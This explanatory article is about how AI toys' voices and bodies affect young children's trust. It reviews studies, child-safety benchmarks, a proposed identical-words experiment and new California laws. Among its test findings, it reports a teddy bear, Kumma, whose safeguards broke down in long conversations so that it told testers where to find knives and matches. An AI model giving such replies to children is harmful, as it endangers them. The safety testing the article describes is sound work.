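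The children used the robot on about six of the eight days and heard 14 stories on average. In a picture test, they recognised 2.6 more of their four words after the eight days than before. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have learned as much from a parent or a plain loudspeaker.

Learning a word from ELLA involves some trust, but nobody offered the children a different meaning, and their parents had chosen the words and were often listening. Some children tried the words out elsewhere. While building a toy, five-year-old Jason used two words he had learned from ELLA, "frisky" for his excitement and "clumsy" when the toy broke, and checked with someone else that he was using them correctly.

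Eight of the nine children who answered said that they liked or loved ELLA. The exception was four-year-old Andrew, who said that "she doesn't want to talk to me" after the speech recognition software failed to understand his request for another story. He took the failure as a rejection, whereas Nina had decided that her toy was broken when something similar happened.

Children who were fond of the robot did not always return to it on their own. According to the parents' diaries, children started 16 of 77 sessions, parents prompted 34, and most of the rest were part of a routine. Some parents noticed their children's excitement fade as the stories became familiar and began to feel like lessons. But over the eight days, the children gave longer answers, and parents said the children also spoke more slowly and clearly to help the robot understand.

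ELLA also sometimes responded to a correct answer as if it were wrong because its software had misheard the child. These errors could have helped test whether children trusted the robot over their own memory of the story, although a child who changed her answer might just have been going along with it. The study recorded the errors as breakdowns and did not measure how children's beliefs changed afterwards.

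ELLA began without a soft covering. In the first three home trials, several children found the robot scary or disliked how it looked, and many gave their answers to an adult instead. The designers added a plush exterior, brighter colours and faces that children could choose and attach. Children then talked to the robot more willingly. But the designers had also shortened the delay before it replied and introduced a friendly first meeting, so the plush may not be the reason for the change.

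### Fond of the toy, or convinced by it?

These observations support two different views of children and AI toys. One is that a soft toy that claims to be a friend wins a child's affection, and with it the child's trust. The Cambridge children's kisses and confidences fit this view, as does Andrew's hurt at being ignored. The other is that children naturally test a toy by questioning it and trying to trick it, and lose interest when it disappoints them.

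The same child can show both kinds of behaviour. Ivy hugged a toy because of its favourite number, and later joked about throwing it in the ocean. In a comic about a toy that changes its story, she imagined prompting it until it told the right version. In another, where the toy gave away a secret, she wanted an apology and planned to tell it no more secrets.

The hugs are weak evidence that children believe what an AI toy says, because liking and belief don't always match, as Stower's experiment showed. Much of the teasing was a response to the toys listening badly, so it is also weak evidence of disbelief. Children's fact-checking is stronger evidence, but they mostly checked answers they already knew or could find in a book they had with them. An AI toy has the most influence over a child's beliefs when she doesn't know the answer and has no book to check.

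Age may also partly explain the difference between the two views. Affection stands out most among the three- to five-year-olds in London, while quizzing and trap-setting stand out most among children aged six and over in Seattle and in the ToyTalk classrooms. But the older children were also in groups or lessons that encouraged them to criticise the machine. Apart from ToyTalk, which had 76 children, the samples were of 14, eight and ten children, so a few outspoken children could change the results.

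None of the studies tested the same words with and without the toy's body, so none can isolate the body's effect. They also provide little evidence about children alone with a toy, because teachers ran ToyTalk, researchers sat with the children in Seattle, and a parent or sibling was present at most of ELLA's sessions.

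## How should a product's influence on young children be tested?

To find out whether a toy's voice or body makes children believe what it says, a researcher has to change the voice or body, keep the words the same, and measure what the children believe. The child-safety tests that researchers and campaigners published in 2025 and 2026 mostly score the words alone. Starting in July 2027, a California law will require companies to assess chatbots' risks to children, but it does not require this kind of experiment.

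### Why a transcript is not enough

Suppose two toys each tell a child, "It's a lanternfish," one in a brisk voice that falls in pitch at the end and the other in a flat voice. If 65% of children believed the brisk toy and 45% believed the flat one, a test based only on transcripts would miss the difference, because the transcripts are identical.

A transcript also leaves out what the child thinks. "Okay" might mean that she believes the toy, is being polite or wants to get on with the game.

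*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the reverse experiment, testing whether machines respond differently to a child's voice. It tested speech models, which take in sound directly instead of a transcript, by giving them the same requests, such as how to use a power drill, in an adult's voice and a child's. Human listeners recognised the child's voice in 98.5% of a sample of clips. GPT-4o-Audio never took the child's voice into account, and the best of the eight systems did so in 49% of its replies. But when the researchers wrote "The speaker is a child" after the request, the best text model responded suitably 92.5% of the time.

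That experiment shows nothing about how children respond to machines, but its method would work just as well in the other direction.

### What child-safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with rules for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks for children send written questions to a language model and score its written replies. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tests whether models refuse unsafe or inappropriate questions from children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) has separate tests for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *SproutBench* (2025) covers 20 types of child safety, including whether replies support children's emotional and social development. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) focuses on risks that come before explicit harm, such as grooming and emotional dependency.

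*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on a benchmark of 500 questions, first without any sign that a child was asking and then with wording that suggested one. Another model judged the replies. The hints improved the replies overall, but the share with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%. A product that adapts to children could therefore become gentler while giving them more false answers to believe.

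Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* comes closest to the age group that developmental psychologists usually study. Its developers compiled 2,312 test prompts in 23 languages, mostly from existing data, while building a companion app for children aged four to eight. The best of four models passed only 38% of the scored items. The app speaks through text-to-speech software, but the benchmark scores only the text.

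Some testers have used finished products. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI playing a child held 1,144 conversations with 11 apps, and another AI gave 47% of the conversations a failing grade. KORA also found that the apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) describes tests of three physical toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. According to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), 27% of the toys' replies were unsuitable for children.

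Short tests can miss problems that appear later in a conversation. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) describes how researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested a teddy bear called Kumma. The bear's safeguards worked at first, but in longer exchanges it told them where to find knives and matches. Its maker withdrew it after PIRG published the results.

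A few benchmarks use speech, but they test how models interpret audio or reply to it. *ChildVox* (2026) measures how well models interpret children's speech and other sounds. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tests models with requests in 11 synthetic child voices, much as VoxSafeBench does.

| Test | Ages | Who or what plays the child | What the test scores |
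|---|---|---|---|
| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | Written questions or a simulated child | Written replies |
| Cohere Labs Community | 4–8 (companion app) | Written prompts | Written replies |
| KORA | 10–17 | A simulated child | Apps' replies and design |
| Wang and colleagues | Not tied to an age group | Recorded or synthetic speech | Replies to spoken requests |
| Common Sense Media | 6–13 | Testers | Physical toys' replies |

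None of these tests measures what a child believes after hearing the reply.

### An experiment with identical words

A test of a product's influence on young children can take most of its design from the selective trust experiment with a single informant. Each child meets a toy that names four familiar objects, such as a spoon and a ball. The toy names all four correctly for half of the children and wrongly for the other half. It then gives invented names to unfamiliar objects. Within each half, half of the children hear a confident voice and the rest hear a neutral one, which makes four groups in all.

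The same speaker records both versions of every sentence, so only the delivery differs. *Robot speech* separates a speaker's voice (timbre and pitch) from features such as speaking rate and variation in prosody. A toy maker needs to compare voices when choosing between two actors, and deliveries when deciding how an actor should read the lines.

After the toy calls an object a "toma", someone who doesn't know which recording the child heard asks, "Is it a toma, or a riff, or are you not sure?" The question offers a choice of names because young children tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions. The researcher also swaps the two names for half of the children, so that a liking for the word "toma" isn't mistaken for trust in the toy. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues found that children preferred one set of answers whoever gave it.

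The researcher must also decide which delivery to use earlier in the test, when the toy names familiar things correctly or incorrectly. A real product usually has one manner, so a company testing its own toy should use the same delivery throughout. But a child may then distrust the confident toy because it was confidently wrong earlier. To measure only how a confident tone affects belief in the new claim, the researcher would record the familiar names neutrally for all the children and vary the delivery afterwards.

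#### Two measures

Let E be the endorsement rate, the share of test questions on which children accept the toy's name. Two differences between the cells are then especially useful:

- Delivery effect = E(confident, inaccurate) − E(neutral, inaccurate)
- Discrimination = E(accurate) − E(inaccurate), calculated separately for each voice

The delivery effect is how much more children believe an unreliable toy when it sounds sure. Discrimination is how well they tell a reliable toy from an unreliable one. These rates are an invented example of the experiment's results.

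| Voice | Accurate history | Inaccurate history | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Confident | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The delivery effect is 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20, so the confident voice leads an extra 20 in every 100 children who have heard the toy make mistakes to trust it. Discrimination falls from 0.35 to 0.20, which means the children still favour the accurate toy, but a toy's past accuracy makes less difference to them.

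A company that reported only the delivery effect could miss whether the voice also changed discrimination. If the confident voice had instead produced rates of 0.95 and 0.60, the delivery effect would still be substantial, at 0.15, but discrimination would stay at 0.35. Children would believe the toy more whatever its record, but they would tell good records from bad just as well as before.

Discrimination can also shrink because children already accept most of what the accurate toy tells them. In the example, they accept 80% in a neutral voice, so a better voice can add at most 20 percentage points. Comparing odds instead of percentages is one way to check whether this limit is the only cause. With the neutral voice, the odds of accepting a name are 4.9 times as high after an accurate history as after an inaccurate one. With the confident voice they are only 3.1 times as high, so the limit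 does not explain the whole drop.

#### A toy that is usually right

The delivery effect applies to a toy that has been wrong about everything, and few companies would sell such a toy. Children have good reason to trust a toy that answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, but they will often accept the five wrong answers too, because they can't tell which ones are wrong.

For such a toy, the accurate column of the table is the better guide. The confident voice raises endorsement there only from 0.80 to 0.85. If a child heard 100 false answers over a year, she would believe about 80 because of the toy's good record, and the confident voice would add about five more. A company should therefore add a condition in which the toy is right about as often as the real product, instead of testing only perfectly accurate and very inaccurate ones.

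#### Adding the body

To test form as well, the researcher can play the same recordings through a teddy bear and a plain box, which doubles the number of conditions from four to eight. Both should use the same loudspeaker, and because fur muffles sound, the researcher should check that the recordings are equally loud and clear where the child sits. The bear should also keep still so that movement doesn't affect the comparison. A hidden person speaking through the box, as in Xu and colleagues' study, could help separate the effect of a human speaker from that of a visible body.

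### How many children the experiment needs

Researchers usually plan an experiment to have 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of the expected size four times in five. They also usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. For two groups of equal size with endorsement rates p and q, and one test question per child, the number of children needed in each group is approximately:

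n = 7.849 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The number 7.849 comes from the chosen power and error rate. The part in square brackets measures how much children's answers vary by chance. For the invented delivery effect, p is 0.65 and q is 0.45. The formula then gives 93.2, so detecting the effect takes 94 children per group.

Detecting the change in discrimination takes many more children because the change is smaller (0.15 instead of 0.20) and depends on four uncertain rates instead of two. The chance variation in all four cells adds up to 0.7625, so each cell needs 7.849 × 0.7625 ÷ 0.15², or 266 children, for a total of 1,064.

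Few experiments on children's trust in machines come close to that. *Living in a digital ecology* had 180 children in six conditions. If each child answered one question, a study of that size would usually miss the change in discrimination. Detecting the five-point advantage that a confident voice gives an accurate toy would take about 900 children in each group.

Asking each child several questions reduces the number of children needed, but not in proportion, because one child's answers tend to be similar. A child may accept or reject all four names depending on how trusting that child is. If r is the correlation between answers from the same child, asking m questions multiplies the required number of children by (1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m. With four questions per child, the invented example needs the following numbers of children.

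| Questions per child | Correlation between answers | Children per group, delivery effect | Children per cell, change in discrimination | Total for four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | — | 94 | 266 | 1,064 |
| 4 | 0 | 24 | 67 | 268 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 38 | 107 | 428 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 59 | 167 | 668 |

Each extra question per child reduces the number of children needed by less than the one before. With a correlation of 0.2, the experiment would need at least 54 children per cell even if each child answered hundreds of questions. Preschoolers tire or change their approach long before answering that many. In White's first experiment, for example, children favoured the fluent puppet for two rounds and then stopped.

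If each child heard both voices, the study would need even fewer children, because the researcher could compare each child's responses to the two. But a child who hears both may start choosing between them, which a child at home with one toy can't do.

Testing physical form as well increases the required sample again. Suppose a study asks whether a confident voice reduces children's discrimination more when it comes from a bear than from a box. If the two changes in discrimination differed by 0.15, the study would need 532 children in each of its eight cells, with one question per child, or more than 4,000 children in all. A company should decide which comparison matters most, and say so publicly, before it starts testing. Otherwise it can search all eight cells for a reassuring result, and it will usually find one.

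### Weaknesses to avoid

Many experiments show children a robot on video, which is cheap and lets families take part from home. But video removes the robot's physical presence. It is also a poor way to study voice, since the recording's loudness and tone vary with each family's computer. Studies of voice, tone or physical form should take place in person, or at least repeat part of the test in person to see whether the result holds.

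The effect of novelty is harder to remove. A talking bear is exciting on the first day, so a single session cannot show whether children will still believe it a month later. Antony and colleagues lent families a storytelling robot for eight days. A similar study could test one group of children on the day the toy arrives and another after a week or two of ordinary use.

Many experiments also use one speaker for each kind of voice, so any difference they find might be due to that speaker rather than the kind of voice. One actress might sound clearer or kinder when she reads confidently, for example. Suppose confident delivery makes no difference on average, but its effect varies from speaker to speaker with a standard deviation of 0.10. An experiment with one speaker would then show an effect of at least 0.10, in one direction or the other, about a third of the time, even with thousands of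 children. If eight speakers each recorded both versions, the average effect across them would be that large less than 1% of the time.

Most samples are small and come from one city or a few schools. Families who volunteer for research may also own more gadgets than other families, or talk about them more. Companies sell the same toy in many countries, but a test in American English can't establish how a Thai-speaking child will respond to the Thai version. The signs of confidence in speech may differ between languages, and so may the model's accuracy. Cohere Labs Community found that even the stronger models passed only 10% to 25% of items in Telugu, Thai and Swahili.

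#### Asking children whether they trust a machine

A questionnaire is quicker than an experiment, but children may use the word "trust" differently from researchers. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* reports that some students aged 10 to 13 deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots worked as intended. A questionnaire would suggest that those students believed answers they knew were false. Conversely, the child in Beelen's pilot study claimed to distrust the robot but believed it anyway.

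In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing trust questionnaires use language and reasoning meant for adults. They started with 289 children and developed a version that asks about a child's general tendency to trust technology and about the system the child has just used. They tested its final structure on 85 children. They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior.

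Even a better questionnaire would measure only the child's attitude, so a researcher who wants to know whether the child believes a particular claim has to ask about that claim. It also helps to measure the other outcomes separately, for instance by asking the child for the object's name a week later, with the toy out of sight, and asking whether the child would like to play with the toy again.

### Adults and simulated children as substitutes

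To check that a "confident" recording sounds confident to young children, researchers should ask a separate group of children of the right age to listen to pairs of recordings and say which speaker sounds surer. Adults are easier to recruit and can provide a useful check, but they hear more in a voice than young children do. In Aguert's experiment, adults nearly always recognised emotion from tone, while five-year-olds did no better than guessing. A recording that sounds very sure to adults might therefore sound no different from an unsure one to a preschooler. A researcher who then found no effect on belief would not know whether the children had ignored the speaker's confidence or failed to hear it.

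Simulated children are language models that researchers instruct to talk like a child of a certain age. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) argues for their use on the grounds that small studies with real children cannot cover every stage of development. Simulated children can also raise subjects such as self-harm without exposing a real child to the reply. They are a sensible choice for finding dangerous replies before a product goes on sale.

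Simulated children are much less suitable for measuring belief. A simulated four-year-old who accepts a false answer may do so because her instructions describe her as trusting. Most simulations also exchange text, so they leave out the product's voice. KORA acknowledges that its AI may not talk as real children do, and that its short conversations miss bonds that form over weeks.

A researcher could check a simulated child by repeating an experiment already done with real children. Behavior like that of the three- and four-year-olds in Pasquini's study would be encouraging, but the model's training data may have included those results. A fairer check would use a new experiment whose results nobody has published.

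When language models judge a product's replies, the pass rate also depends on which model is used. When Cohere Labs Community compared five judges, GPT-5.4 passed 16% of replies while the others passed 33% to 39%. GPT-5.4 ranked the replies in much the same order as the others, but its threshold for passing was higher. A company could therefore improve its published pass rate by switching judges without changing the toy.

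### Telling children things that are not true

The design above tests whether children believe a toy's errors, and it needs less deception than one might expect. A child who hears the toy call a spoon a duck already knows the right word. The toy also calls an unfamiliar object a toma, but that name is invented, so the child learns nothing false about anything important. The researchers should still tell the child afterwards that the word was made up.

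Studies that use real facts need more care. In Wojcik's experiment, a woman told children that the thorny dragon lives in Israel. Going home with that belief does a child little harm, but she has learned something false from people her parents trusted. The experimenter should tell her the right answer and then check that she has learned it, because she may hear a correction and not remember it. Researchers should never use false claims about medicines, electricity or whom to go home with, even if they plan to correct them.

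*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* shows how complicated consent can be. The researchers' software rewrote some chatbot replies to make them fluent but wrong, with no on-screen notice to the students. A university ethics board approved the study, parents gave written consent and the students agreed to take part. But all students did the same classroom activities whether or not they had consented to the research, so it seems that withholding consent kept a student's data out of the study but did not prevent the student from seeing false answers.

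There is a good argument for not warning children that the toy will make mistakes. A child who knows this may check its answers more carefully than she would at home, and the experiment would then underestimate the toy's influence. The experimenter can tell parents the full plan in advance, as long as they do not pass it on to the child. The experimenter can also tell the child that she may stop whenever she likes, and should watch for signs that she wants to, since a four-year-old may not say so to an adult.

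Explaining the test to a child afterwards can do some good. An experimenter might say, "We made the bear get some answers wrong. Bears like this can make mistakes even when they sound sure." But this could also make the child warier of toys that are usually right, so a careful researcher would check a few weeks later what the child had concluded.

A researcher may tell 100 children four made-up words, while a company's toy might give thousands of children real errors that nobody corrects. It would be odd to hold the researcher to a higher standard than the company. That is a reason to test toys before they go on sale, as the University of Cambridge researchers recommend, but not to relax the rules for experiments.

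### What laws and toy standards require

Toy safety rules do not usually cover what a toy tells a child. TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* describes them as built mostly around physical hazards. A toy bear with securely fastened eyes could pass such checks regardless of its voice.

California has gone further than other American states. On 10 September 2026 its governor signed two laws on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that respond in a humanlike way and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. One of the laws forbids anyone to make or sell toys containing these chatbots in the state until 1 January 2031. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), a legislation tracker's copy of the law, defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's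 office, describes the ban as the first of its kind in the country. *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reported in early December that the ban was still to come.

Whether the ban applies depends partly on a product's form. A company may not sell the chatbot in a teddy bear, but it may offer the same chatbot in a phone app under different rules. The law also exempts stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions. Lawmakers singled out toys for several reasons, including sexual and dangerous replies, so the case for the ban does not depend on children believing a bear more than a loudspeaker. But the bear-and-box experiment would help lawmakers decide whether to keep the distinction after 2031.

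Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, opposed the ban, arguing that it would leave researchers knowing as little in 2031 as they do now. TechRepublic cites a Cambridge review that found only seven relevant studies of generative AI toys and children under five. The ban will make it harder to watch Californian families use these toys at home, and the law has no exception for toys that researchers build themselves. But it does not stop the experiment with identical words, because a bear that plays recordings does not adapt its replies to the child and so is not a companion chatbot.

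The second law, known as Adam's Law, covers companion chatbots that children can use, whatever their form. From 1 July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot or substantially changing an existing one. They must also submit to independent audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls it the only American law to require both.

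The law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires the assessment to cover a chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation", which could include its voice. But the harms it must consider are physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. A child's false belief that a berry is safe to eat might count if it led her to eat one, but a false belief about fish does not.

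The law also forbids a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, and companies must take reasonable steps to prevent such claims. An auditor can look for them in a transcript. It is less clear what an auditor should do about a toy that never claims to have feelings but speaks in a tender, trembling voice. It is also unclear whether giving a chatbot a more confident voice would count as a substantial change and require a new assessment.

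Companies must test their products with children, but only to see whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. They must run the first of these tests by 2028 and repeat them every two years. A company already bringing in representative groups of children could add a few questions about invented names.

The law requires a company that relies only on public benchmarks to justify running no other evaluations. These benchmarks mostly score written replies, so an auditor could reasonably ask a company that sells a talking product how it knows what effect the voice has on young children.
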